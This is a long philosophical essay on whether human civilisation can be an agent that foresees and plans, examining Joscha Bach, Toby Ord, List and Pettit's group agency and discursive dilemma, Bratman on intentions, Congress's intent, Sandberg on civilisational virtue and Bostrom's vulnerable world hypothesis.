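# Can a civilisation plan ahead? Sentience, foresight and the comparison between collective and individual agency

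## What is meant by saying that a civilisation is not sentient and does not plan?

Writers in political philosophy, cognitive science and the study of long-term risks sometimes compare a civilisation to a single person. A person can notice a danger years away, decide what to do about it, and then do it. These writers ask whether human society as a whole has anything like that ability, and some answer that it does not. By "civilisation" they usually mean today's worldwide human society, with its states, firms and other institutions, rather than one culture among many.

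Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist who has built computer models of how minds perceive and make decisions, gives one of the bluntest versions of the claim that a civilisation is not sentient and does not plan. He has made it mostly through scattered remarks in long podcast conversations rather than in a worked-out argument. He comes closest to a full statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics and Moving Towards Beneficial* (2021), a conversation with the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Bach says there that a sustainable civilisation would have to plan a few generations ahead and act on its models, whereas our civilisation's projections all somehow stop in 2100. He then asks how anyone could bring about "such a sentient civilization".

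Bach calls a system sentient if it understands what it is, what its role in its environment is, and how it relates to the universe around it. This is closer to self-understanding than to what most philosophers mean by "sentience", which is the capacity to feel, for example to feel pain. Bach counts physics as part of becoming sentient, along with attempts to reverse-engineer the mind and to get society to work, which suggests that he thinks sentience comes in degrees.

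The claim that our civilisation is not sentient is an inference from what Bach says, not a quotation. He asks how to bring about a sentient civilisation, which implies that we don't already have one, and his phrase "unlike ours" suggests the same.

### Intel, which knows what it is and feels nothing

Bach distinguishes sentience from consciousness most clearly in a 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 083*. On his account, consciousness is a system's real-time model of its own attention and of whatever it is attending to. In people, this model combines sense data into one coherent present moment and lets them direct their attention to their own plans and memories. Felt experience usually accompanies it.

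His example of sentience without consciousness is the chip maker Intel, where he had worked in the research labs. Intel is sentient because it has a good model of what it is (partly a legal one), its actions, its values and its direction. It isn't conscious because it has no attention that turns back on itself.

One objection is that Intel's employees do all of this understanding, and that the company is just a name for them. Bach agrees that people do most of the thinking, but says this doesn't matter, because they have to submit to the roles they fill, and other information-processing systems could in principle fill the same roles. For example, if the accountant who knows what Intel owes resigns, her successor will give the same answer from the same books. The knowledge belongs more to the post than to the person, so it seems fair enough to call it the company's.

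If a company can pass Bach's test without feeling anything, a civilisation could too, so a lack of feelings is not enough to show that ours is not sentient in Bach's sense. Few people would dispute that a civilisation has no feelings, though some philosophers of mind would, and not much would follow from it. If ours fails the test, it lacks something that Intel has, which is probably the structure of roles. Many people study humanity, and some of them understand a great deal about it, but none of them holds a post in which their understanding counts as humanity's own and binds everyone else.

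### The swarm and the child

Bach is harsher about the species than about companies. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, he compares humanity to locusts in their swarming phase, eating up the resources they depend on. He says people are smart enough to see that they are in this mode but not obviously smart enough to stop.

Aguirre found this frustrating. He saw no serious technological obstacle to a sustainable civilisation with a high quality of life, and thought it wouldn't be that hard to achieve if people could coordinate. Bach replied that coordinating is the hard part, because everybody acts on their current incentives. Anyone who wants a different outcome must therefore change everybody else's incentives with only the means of one individual.

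Two years later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he said that individual people are slightly coherent over very short periods, but that "as a species, we are children". Humanity makes decisions that look good in the short run and may prove disastrous in the long run. He attributed this partly to delayed feedback. People feel the consequences of some actions only generations later, and the damage keeps growing even after the actions stop. He drew on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 Club of Rome study that used a computer simulation to trace how population, industry and pollution might develop together. Fridman asked whether humanity might keep coming close to disaster but always avoid it. Bach thought this possible but unlikely.

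He gave a rather different explanation the same year in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. He said that people do not plan very far ahead because looking far ahead makes them uncomfortable, and that elites have no plans for the future because, since the Second World War, it has changed faster than anyone could forecast.

These explanations do not fit together very well, because the locusts can see what is coming and carry on, while the elites can't see it. Perhaps Bach has different dangers in mind, resources and climate for the locusts and technology for the elites, in which case both explanations could be right. But the remedies differ, since better forecasts would help the elites but not a swarm that already has a decent forecast.

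The year 2100, which he mentions, was 79 years away in 2021. That is roughly three generations, about as far ahead as he says a sustainable civilisation should look, so the projections he complains about come close to meeting his own standard for foresight. His remaining complaint is that nobody acts on them.

One of Bach's tweets, which Fridman read back to him in the 2023 interview, fits poorly with this claim. It describes humanity as "a sentient species", and also as a beautiful child that will run until it steps past the cliff. If Bach was using "sentient" in his own sense, he was saying that humanity does understand what it is, though maybe he only meant that individual humans do. Either way, his complaint in the tweet is that humanity has no concept of submitting to reason or to a duty towards future survival, which is mostly a criticism of its conduct. Bach's own words therefore support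 "humanity does not plan" better than "humanity is not sentient". So far, both claims rest mainly on his judgement, since he offers a diagnosis in these conversations without reporting any measurements.

### Ord's adolescent

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on threats to humanity's survival, reached a similar view through ethics. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself, while its wisdom has grown only falteringly. He argues that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes it could never recover from.

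In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, an essay of the same year, Ord compares humanity to an adolescent. He writes that a typical species survives for around a million years and that humanity is about 200,000 years old, which is like being sixteen in a life of eighty years. Like an adolescent, humanity is rapidly gaining strength and the ability to get itself into trouble, and it grabs short-term benefits while neglecting long-term costs. Unlike an adolescent, it has no guardian to steer it away from dangers it doesn't yet understand.

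The arithmetic is weak support for comparing humanity to a teenager. We can't infer how wise a particular species is at a given age from the average lifespan of a species, and a sixteen-year-old can expect to mature more or less on schedule, while humanity has no such assurance. The observation that humanity's power is outpacing its judgement still holds, but it doesn't depend on the comparison.

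Ord grants that humanity is "not a coherent agent". Its members disagree deeply about what to do, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he says that this is true of all collective agents, and that people still happily speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. The point of speaking this way about humanity is to ask what people could accomplish if they acted together, or what responsibilities they share. He cites the eradication of smallpox as a project too large for any one country to complete alone.

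Ord and Bach differ more than their comparisons with children and teenagers suggest. Bach thinks a company can have a kind of self-understanding that the wider civilisation is still struggling towards, while Ord thinks companies, countries and humanity all suffer from the same incoherence. Ord seems too quick to group them together. A board can settle a quarrel inside a company by voting, and the losers mostly go along with it or leave, whereas humanity has no such vote and nobody can leave. A thing can also have interests without being able to act on them, as a newborn baby does. So Ord has given a good reason to talk about what would be good for humanity, but whether humanity can do anything about it remains open.

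### Four questions inside one claim

The statement "Civilisation is not sentient and does not plan" contains at least four questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others. Everyday cases are enough to show this.

1. Is a civilisation an agent? An agent is a system that forms a picture of the world, has goals, and acts on the picture to reach them. Bach's own definition is close to this: in a later conversation, published by Rutt, in *EP 334 Worldviews*, he describes an agent as a controller that models the future and lets the states it desires there drive what it does now. A traffic jam consists of agents, since every driver in it has a map and a destination, but the jam itself isn't trying to get anywhere. A *group agent*, by contrast, would be a group organised so that the group as a whole meets the conditions.

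2. Is it conscious? That is, does it have felt experience, so that there is something it is like to be that system? A driverless taxi tracks the cars around it, has a destination and steers towards it. It is an agent by the definition above, and yet few people suppose that it feels anything when it brakes.

3. Does it understand itself? This is sentience in Bach's sense. Someone coming round from a general anaesthetic may feel pain and nausea quite vividly before she has any idea who she is or why she is lying there. She is conscious and, for a minute or so, does not understand her own situation at all.

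4. Does it plan? A smoker may know precisely what cigarettes are doing to his lungs, and know too that he is the sort of person who always promises to stop after the holidays. His self-understanding is excellent. He lights another one anyway.

The inference from the second question to the fourth needs the most care. A civilisation may be unable to plan because there is nobody "in there" to do the planning, but that needs an argument of its own. Bach, for one, can't rely on this inference, because he thinks a machine might get the same work done in other ways, without consciousness.

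The first question is harder than it may seem from the traffic jam example. Bach tells Rutt that money connects eight billion people into a global intelligence that exchanges goods, services and ideas. If so, humanity is already much more organised than a traffic jam. But exchange on that scale could happen without humanity as a whole having a goal, and an agent must have a goal. The journal article *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* treats it as an open question whether intelligence can operate at the scale of a planet, and whether it has already begun to.

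### The parts of a plan

Planning can also be divided into three parts: foreseeing later outcomes (foresight), choosing a course in light of them (decision), and keeping to it (follow-through). A woman of thirty who saves for her old age has to realise that her wages will stop one day, decide how much to put aside each month, and keep paying it even in the year when her car breaks down. Failing at any one of these is enough to leave her poor at seventy, but each failure would call for different advice.

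A society can keep to a plan and still revise it. Bach offers a useful test in an earlier interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Joscha Bach* of 2021. He says that when a person revises her own habits, she identifies what is going wrong, changes something, and predicts what the change will achieve. If the prediction fails, she changes back or tries something else. He asks whether societies treat their laws this way, with each law stating its aim and lapsing automatically if it doesn't achieve it. He plainly thinks they mostly don't. A society is planning well when it drops a policy that hasn't achieved its stated aim, but it is failing to follow through when it drops one because this year's burden is annoying, though everyone knew about that burden beforehand.

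Bach's example in that interview is the American response to Covid-19. He holds that the right measures were visible early in 2020, including closing the airports and having nursing-home staff live on site so that they would not carry the virus in, but that the authorities did not take them. On his account, the failure was one of decision rather than foresight. Fridman recalled that in the early days it was unclear how dangerous the virus would be. If Fridman is right, part of the failure was one of foresight after all. He also defended muddling through more generally, arguing that societies often leave a problem until the last minute and then innovate their way out, much as he himself gets by on too little sleep.

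The disagreement about Covid shows why the parts of planning are harder to tell apart in a society than in a person. The woman with the pension foresees the need, decides to save and sets the money aside herself. In a country, epidemiologists may foresee a pandemic, ministers may decide how to prepare, and thousands of hospital managers and care workers may bear the burden of preparing, some of them after an election has replaced the ministers. "The country saw it coming" may then mean only that somebody in the country did.

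## When does a group of people count as an agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give the fullest account of what it would take for a country itself, and not just somebody in it, to foresee something and act on it. In *Group agency* (2011), they argue that some groups, such as companies, churches and states, are agents over and above their members.

List and Pettit use "over and above" to mean only that a company's opinions can differ from those of its members, sometimes drastically. They don't believe in a group spirit that exists independently of the members. If you could copy all the members of a company, with their opinions and their readiness to follow its procedures, you would have copied the company's opinions too.

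Their three conditions for agency are again a picture of the world, goals, and the capacity to act on the two together. These conditions are deliberately easy to meet, and one of their examples is a small robot that finds bottles lying on a table and stands them upright. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) contrasts this robot with a sunflower. The sunflower reliably turns to face the sun but copes with only one kind of change, whereas the robot adjusts its actions to bottles of different shapes at different distances.

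This flexibility also separates a group agent from people who merely act together. Suppose a child is drowning and the strangers on the beach form a human chain to reach her. They clearly share an intention. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, you and I share an intention when each of us intends that we do the thing, each intends it because we both do, and all of this is common knowledge between us. The people on the beach could meet that standard within seconds. But Pettit says that nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what such helpful individuals would come up with. A lifeboat service, however, has a standing purpose and procedures for working out what to do in new situations, which Pettit calls a plan for making plans.

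The members of a group agent also have to know that they are playing a part in it, unlike bees in a hive, but they don't have to like it. Somebody who takes a factory job to avoid starving still helps to make up the company, so a group can be an agent without being democratic or even decent.

### Three votes about one danger

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought a group could form an opinion by appointing one person to speak for all its members. That works, but Pettit points out that the result looks more like one powerful individual with many helpers than like a group agent. Hobbes also thought majority voting would work, but List and Pettit disagree.

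Suppose that the three-member board of a chemical company is deciding whether to halt a production line. The members agree that they should halt it if the risk is serious and halting would reduce it, and otherwise not. They vote like this:

| | Is the risk serious? | Would halting reduce it? | Should we halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

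No member has reasoned badly. B thinks the risk is serious but that the chemicals would be just as dangerous sitting in the tanks. C thinks halting would reduce the risk but that the risk isn't serious. Yet the board as a whole holds that the risk is serious, that halting would reduce it, and that it shouldn't halt. This happens because different pairs of members make up the two majorities. A and B accept the first premise, A and C accept the second, and only A accepts both.

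The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that three judges may find by majority that a defendant caused the harm, and by majority that he had a duty of care, but also by majority that he isn't liable. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that this problem can arise in any group that reasons together, and calls it the discursive dilemma. The group can follow its members' majority views on every question, or it can keep its own views consistent, but it can't be certain of doing both.

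His most extreme example is a worker-owned company whose members are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. The sacrifice is justified only if three premises hold: the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. If each of three workers rejects a different premise, every premise passes by two votes to one, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice. The premises the group accepts therefore support a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

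### What the party promised in March

A group might try to avoid the problem by voting only on what to do, not on why. Many committees do this because their members would never agree on the reasons. Pettit replies that this only postpones the problem, because this year's decisions become premises for next year's.

He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. Its three members, or three equal factions, see things as follows:

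| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| B | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each faction has a budget that adds up. A would pay for defence by cutting other things, B would do the reverse, and C would raise taxes. But the party has now promised more of everything with no extra money. (The example leaves out borrowing, which is how a real party might well get out of it, for a while.)

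So the party can't decide each vote without regard to its earlier ones. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose builds up a record of judgments about how to pursue it, and sooner or later only one answer to a new question will fit that record. If the group ignores the record, its actions will undo one another and can't all serve the same purpose. It will also lose the trust of its members and of outsiders. It may occasionally reverse an earlier decision when it has a reason to, but if it always settles a conflict by dropping the older commitment, nobody can rely on anything it says.

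This matters for the comparison between a society and a person. If our chemical company's board held its three votes in March, June and September, and no member lost their nerve or changed their mind, an observer would still see the board recognise a danger, identify a remedy and then fail to go through with it. He would probably conclude that the board had lost its nerve. A pattern that would suggest weakness or forgetfulness in a person can come from counting votes in a group.

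A drawback of letting earlier votes bind later ones is that whoever sets the order of the votes decides the budget, even though the members' opinions stay the same. If the party settles taxes and defence first, it has to cut other spending. If it settles defence and other spending first, it has to raise taxes. If it settles taxes and other spending first, it has to cut defence.

### Why a better way of counting won't help

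Maybe simple majorities are the problem and some cleverer rule would avoid it. In 2002 List and Pettit published a theorem that rules this out, given some conditions. A rule, in their sense, takes every member's yes-or-no judgments on a set of connected propositions and turns them into one set of judgments for the group. At a minimum the set contains two propositions, their conjunction, and the denials of these. No rule can meet all four of the following conditions:

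- *Universal domain.* The rule works for any combination of views the members might hold, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- *Collective rationality.* The group's judgments are consistent, and they are complete, meaning that for each proposition the group accepts either it or its denial.
- *Anonymity.* All members count equally, so it makes no difference who holds which view.
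- *Systematicity.* The group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that same proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

This is easy to check by hand with three board members. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of yes votes matters, and that the same number has to produce the same result on every question. Two members say the risk is serious and one denies it. The board has to accept either the claim or its denial and reject the other, so two votes and one vote must have opposite results. That leaves two possible rules. If two votes are enough and one isn't, the board accepts both premises and rejects halting, as in the table. Under the stranger rule that one vote is enough and two aren't, the board rejects both premises and decides to halt anyway. Larger boards run into the same problem, and if the number of members is even, a tied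 vote is already enough to break any such rule.

Groups can still have coherent views, but the theorem means that a group with coherent views has given up at least one of the four conditions. It might give up universal domain and hope that discussion brings the members' views into line, which sometimes happens but nobody can guarantee. It might give up completeness, for example by acting only when everyone agrees, but then it will reach no view on many urgent questions. It could give up anonymity and let the chair decide everything. List and Pettit prefer to relax systematicity, in particular the requirement that the group decide each question independently of the others.

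### Letting the premises decide

The standard way to do this is premise-based voting. The board votes on whether the risk is serious and whether halting the line would reduce it, then accepts the conclusion that follows. Both premises pass, so the board halts the line. Its views are now consistent, and it can give reasons for its decision, which matters if a court or an insurer asks.

It has also halted the line against the wishes of two of its three members. In the electrocution case, premise-based voting would overrule everybody. I don't think this objection is decisive, since people often accept the result of a procedure even when they would have voted against that result, but it does mean that it matters a lot who chooses the premises. If the agenda had included "we can afford to halt", the group might have decided differently.

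Premise-based voting also rewards dishonesty. B believes that the risk is serious but doesn't want to halt. If he sees how the vote is going, he can say he thinks the risk is minor. The first premise then fails, and he gets the outcome he wanted. C can do the same with the second premise. A group that adopts this method to have better reasons may therefore be misled about what its members believe.

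Other methods have different drawbacks. A group can divide the labour, so that toxicologists judge the first premise and engineers the second, but this treats members unequally. Or it can use what Pettit calls a straw-vote procedure, in which the members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against their earlier votes. If the votes conflict, the members find the smallest set that can't all be kept and discuss which one to give up. Our board would have to decide that the risk isn't serious after all, that halting won't help, or that it should halt, and each of these goes against a majority. If nobody will change their vote, the board has failed as an agent on this matter, and Pettit says that such a group might have to dissolve.

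### What a decision is for

Bratman's work helps explain why it matters so much that earlier decisions are binding. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention settles a question, so other thinking can build on it. He rejected the view that an intention is just a desire combined with a belief.

Suppose a nurse in Leeds decides in January that she will move to Lisbon in September. Her plan is partial, because she doesn't yet know where she will live or which hospital will hire her. But it already gives her new problems to solve, such as finding a flat, and rules out some options, such as signing a two-year lease in Leeds. She will reconsider if she has a reason to, such as her mother falling ill, but otherwise she keeps to the plan. Bratman thinks that creatures like us need intentions of this kind because we have limited time to think, and because other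 people need to know what we are going to do.

*Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022) extends the theory to organisations, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of social rules. Roughly, an organisation rests on rules of procedure about who decides what, and enough of its participants accept and follow these rules, perhaps for different reasons. The organisation's intentions are the results of these procedures. They don't need to match what the participants personally want, and the organisation doesn't need anything like a person's rich web of beliefs and desires.

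This gives us a fairly practical way to tell whether an organisation has a plan. Suppose the chemical company's board resolves to halt the line by November. It can leave the exact date to the engineers and the redeployment of staff to the personnel department. But if the sales director can still sign a contract for deliveries from that line in December, and nobody asks her about it, the board has expressed a wish and hasn't formed a plan in Bratman's sense. The same check would work on a government that adopts a target for 2050 and goes on approving projects that are incompatible with it.

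### When the group decides and nobody moves

An agent can make a good plan and then fail to act on it. Philosophers use the Greek word *akrasia* for acting against your own judgment, as a smoker does when he knows that cigarettes are harming him. Pettit, in *Akrasia, collective and individual*, argues that groups can be akratic too, starting from Plato's comparison between the constitution of a city and that of a soul. He defines an agent as akratic if its beliefs and intentions require a certain response and it fails to respond under normal conditions. Failures caused by compulsions, blind spots or outside intimidation don't count, because those conditions aren't normal.

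Only an integrated group, one that keeps its judgments consistent as a group, can be akratic in this sense. Most of the drivers in a traffic jam may think there should be fewer cars on the road, but they aren't akratic as a group, because they haven't formed a joint judgment to act against.

Such a group can fail to carry out its decisions because it can act only through its members. In his 2003 chapter, Pettit insists that each member remains a person who decides whether to act in the group's name or their own. Suppose the board has voted on the premises and the line is therefore to halt, but B, who runs the plant, never wanted this. He can delay the halt without openly rebelling, by ordering another inspection or waiting for a quieter month.

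Together, these two parts of Pettit's work point to a problem with premise-based voting, which keeps a group consistent by letting it reach decisions that its members reject but then have to carry out. The better a group avoids contradictions in this way, the more it may depend on people doing things they voted against. To follow through on its decisions, a group needs a sound voting procedure and either members who accept the procedure even when they lose or some way of making them comply.

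Pettit describes akrasia as a constitutional disorder, in which a group presents itself as a single agent and then fails to be one. That seems right to me in the plant manager's case, but I'm less sure about the requirement of normal conditions. If B's bonus depends on output, I would say that pressure is part of how the company works rather than an abnormal condition, because the company wrote the bonus scheme. In that case the company should rewrite the scheme, and another vote about the danger won't help.

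*Weakness of Political Will* (2024) argues that when people blame inaction on a "lack of political will", they are accusing a government of akrasia. This reading is useful but doesn't fit every case. People also complain about political will when a government has never agreed that anything should be done, and a cabinet that is still divided hasn't yet made a decision it could be weak-willed about.

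Groups have one advantage over individuals here. If I tell you that I intend to stop smoking and then don't, I can say that I misread my own mind. Pettit points out in the 2023 article that a company can't make this excuse, because its authorised voice creates the intention by announcing it. A company can also pledge not to change its mind, if it has enough to gain from being known to keep its word. But the pledge is only as strong as that incentive, and new owners who care less about the company's reputation may decide that they would gain more by breaking it.

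### Is it all a figure of speech?

In the electrocution case, the group decides to give up the pay rise although no worker thinks that it should, so adding up the workers' views on that question can't give the group's view. This gives Pettit a good answer to a simple version of the view, which many people will share, that "the board believes" is just a short way of talking about A, B and C. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that version in the 1970s. He wrote that to say the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are.

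A subtler sceptic can say that the three workers' votes and the procedure explain everything that happens, and that the extra agent is a fiction, though perhaps a useful one. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) defends a view of this kind against List and Pettit. In another article, he examines their claim that treating groups as agents helps us explain and predict what groups do. He thinks List and Pettit underestimate strategic behaviour among members, but he doesn't deny that we may be right to hold some groups responsible for their actions.

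B's dishonest vote shows that the board's record and purposes aren't enough to predict whether it would halt the line. You would also have to know that B is willing to lie about the risk. This seems to me a strong point about how groups reach decisions, but a weaker one about what happens afterwards. Once the board has recorded that the risk is minor, the insurers, the engineers and next year's board will all proceed on that basis, whatever B privately thinks, so you need to know the board's official view to predict what they will do. Much of what we want to know about planning concerns what happens after the vote. So I think the idea of group agency keeps most of its usefulness despite Moen's argument, whether or not we call it a fiction.

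In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a critical notice of List and Pettit's book, the economist Robert Sugden (2012) raises a different doubt. The book's argument depends on the premise that a group with inconsistent views isn't much of an agent. But people often have inconsistent views. A man can believe that he is careful with money while remembering that he overspent last month, and nobody concludes that he isn't an agent.

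Pettit already asks for rationality only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions, and he accepts that a group may sometimes live with an inconsistency. But he can't see how a group could do this generally and still be effective or credible. I think the requirement could be looser still. A planning group needs consistency among the judgments that guide the same course of action, but it can probably be quite inconsistent about the rest. It does a company little harm if its marketing department and its lawyers describe the same product differently, but a lot of harm if one department is winding down a factory while another is expanding it.

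The philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer, in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, makes the opposite objection, that List and Pettit ask for too little. They begin with the bottle-righting robot and later expect group agents to reflect critically and respond to reasons, but in her view they never explain how the two fit together. A robot's program makes it the robot it is, but a group has to choose its procedure, and it must already be an agent to judge which procedure suits it. She argues that a normative identity is what makes a group an agent. A university or a cartel, for example, has a constitution, in the broad sense of a legal form and a set of aims, which gives it standards for judging whether its actions make sense.

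Pettit answers part of this in his 2003 chapter. He notes that members can't vote on every procedure, because they would need a procedure for that vote, and so on forever. Some procedures have to be in force simply because everyone goes along with them. The people who found a company are already agents, so they can choose its first rules before it exists. Pettit also distinguishes a mere agent from an institutional person, which can avow its views and answer criticism when it doesn't live up to them. These abilities go beyond the robot's.

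But Pauer-Studer is right that a procedure alone doesn't determine which premises should matter to a group. Our board agreed to consider only the risk and whether halting would reduce it. A board whose charter requires it to maximise profit might have started with the cost. So to know whether an institution can plan for the distant future, we should look at what its founding rules require it to value, as well as how it votes.

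### Congress, "they" or "it"?

The United States Congress is a good test case because it makes important decisions, yet many scholars deny that it has intentions. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle gave the classic argument in "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" (1992). Members vote for the same bill for different reasons, and there may be no fact about what "the majority" wanted.

The second point relies on an old puzzle about voting. Suppose there are three bills, X, Y and Z. One member prefers X to Y and Y to Z, another prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and a third prefers Z to X and X to Y. Then X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Whichever bill wins, a majority would have preferred another, and the winner depends on the order of the votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general theorem along these lines, and List and Pettit's theorem is related to it. Shepsle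 concluded that "legislative intent" is an oxymoron.

Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, points out that several rival schools of legal thought start from the idea that a large body like Congress has no actual intention about the sort of hard question that ends up in court. Manning notes that people often associate this idea with just one of them, the textualists, who want courts to stick to the words of a statute.

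One reply is that the sceptics are wrong to look for a mind. Victoria Nourse argues in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* that groups like Congress plainly act and make decisions, and that their "intent" is just the meaning of those decisions, which we find by looking at how the legislature works. I think this is enough to defend the claim that Congress decides things, but not the claim that it has a view on matters its decisions never touched. A plan that has to last for decades will run into many such matters.

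List and Pettit could also accept everything Shepsle says about voting cycles, since their theorem implies that counting votes cannot be relied on to produce a coherent will. They think coherence has to come from the group's structure. Shepsle's earlier work supports this by arguing that committees and rules of procedure can keep a legislature's choices stable when majority voting alone would not.

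Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that the intentions of Congress are a fiction but gives a reason I find more helpful. Congress lacks a corporation's structure of delegation, through which some people can settle what the whole body means to do. The trouble isn't that Congress has many members, since a corporation does too, or that nobody can add up their separate intentions.

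If that is right, being an agent depends more on organisation than on size or harmony, and groups can be more or less organised. We can criticise a political party for being inconsistent. Pettit compares this with an opinion poll which finds that the public wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. Each person polled may have a sensible budget in mind, and there is nobody to complain to, because the public never undertook to make its answers consistent.

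## Is humanity as a whole an agent?

Humanity looks more like the public in an opinion poll than like a political party. It has no charter or members' meeting, and nobody can announce a decision that commits everyone else. Most philosophical accounts of group agency therefore imply that humanity isn't an agent. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, has made the fullest case that it might become one and already meets some of the requirements.

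### Can a civilisation have a character?

In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Sandberg (2025) takes up Ord's comparison of humanity with an adolescent. If humanity can be reckless or impatient, there must be something that has those faults. So he asks what a civilisation would have to be like for it to make sense to praise or blame its character.

He defines a civilisation as "a cohesive, long-range (social) structure with a high degree of coordination", rather than by the usual marks such as cities and irrigation. Such a structure changes its surroundings in an organised way, for reasons that persist over long periods. It can remain the same civilisation even when its parts change. Egypt replaced its institutions from one dynasty to the next, and Japan transformed its society in the Meiji Restoration, yet each arguably remained the same civilisation.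 He admits that people can dispute whether the world as a whole has enough coordination yet. If it doesn't, a single human civilisation may come into existence only later.

He next argues that a civilisation can think in a distributed way, working out things that no member could work out alone. Navigating a naval vessel takes more skill than any one sailor has. Scientists are often biased, but the routines of science slowly weed out their mistakes. His largest example is how human civilisation has become greener. Individual scientists noticed certain dangers, activists made them a public issue, and national and international bodies debated them and responded with laws and treaties.

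This is a good example because it includes foresight, a decision and at least some follow-through. But it leaves open whether humanity made one decision or about two hundred governments each made their own after reading the same reports.

Sandberg doesn't count every useful result of human interaction as collective thought. A market can make a country richer without any trader aiming at that, but he says the market itself isn't reflecting on anything. He requires some of a civilisation's parts to consider what the whole is doing and be able to change it, but he doesn't require the civilisation to have feelings.

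### Bretton Woods and the earthquake

An old objection is that humanity can't choose anything because its history follows fixed laws. The writer Winwood Reade held in 1872 that a man is a free agent as an individual but "as a species the offspring of necessity". Gases give the idea some support, because we can calculate a gas's pressure without knowing the complicated path each molecule takes. If markets and populations work the same way, human history simply happens, and blaming humanity for it makes no more sense than blaming a gas for expanding.

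Sandberg replies that small events often don't average out. He borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that new ideas shape history and nobody can predict an idea before somebody has it. He also compares history to earthquakes. The overall distribution of their sizes is very regular, but a particular earthquake probably begins when one crystal grain slips and sets others moving. His historical example is the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and made the dollar the world's reserve currency. The outcome depended on who attended, what they believed and a fair amount of chance.

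This answers the fatalist, but it doesn't show that humanity is an agent. An earthquake also depends on a single grain, and the earth's crust is not an agent. For humanity to be one, large outcomes would have to depend on reasons, and those reasons would have to be humanity's own in some sense. Bretton Woods meets the first condition, since the delegates argued about how to run the world economy and wrote rules that governments followed for decades. It meets the second less well, because a group of states made a decision that affected nearly everybody. The delegates spoke for their governments, the Soviet Union took part and then stayed out, and most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no say.

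The opposite worry is that if one meeting can change so much, history is just noise. Sandberg answers that people build institutions to reduce this kind of uncertainty, and he cites the medieval Catholic Church, which coordinated action on a very large scale.

He concludes that humanity has little autonomy now, though far more than it had a few centuries ago. In his view, an autonomous agent controls its actions through reflection and its own choices. Humanity has institutions in which people can reflect on its course, but they have too little control over what it does, because the world is divided into sovereign states. The Montreal Protocol and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty show that it sometimes manages to act. He thinks it may be slowly gaining autonomy, perhaps with help from AI, but he doesn't say how to measure the gain. His view would be weakened if international bodies multiplied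 for several decades while powerful states went on ignoring them whenever complying went against their interests.

### Planning by definition

A weak point in the argument is Sandberg's claim that a civilisation "by definition must have some long-range planning". This definition makes it true that our civilisation plans, whatever the evidence, but we would still need to find out whether humanity plans before we could call it a civilisation in this sense.

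The same thing happens with agency. He suggests that a civilisation may well be a moral agent because its members can coordinate on a large scale, but he notes that this potential is part of his definition. Potential is also a rather weak condition for agency. The strangers on Pettit's beach had the potential to coordinate before anyone was drowning, but that didn't make them a group agent.

To fix this, we can start with worldwide human society as it is and ask whether it meets the definition. Whether humanity is an agent then becomes a question of fact again, and he is much less confident about the answer. His account of patience is more useful here. A patient civilisation has long-range plans because it understands its situation, and it can restrain short-term impulses, whether its members' or its own. A village that stores grain every autumn only because custom demands it would not qualify,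 even if the grain keeps it well fed through the winter. No definition settles whether humanity is patient in this sense.

### Nobody in charge

The case for no starts from the sovereign states that Sandberg sees as the main obstacle. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition". As Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes it, this condition has three features:

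- States can't watch their populations closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very diverse motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

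Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

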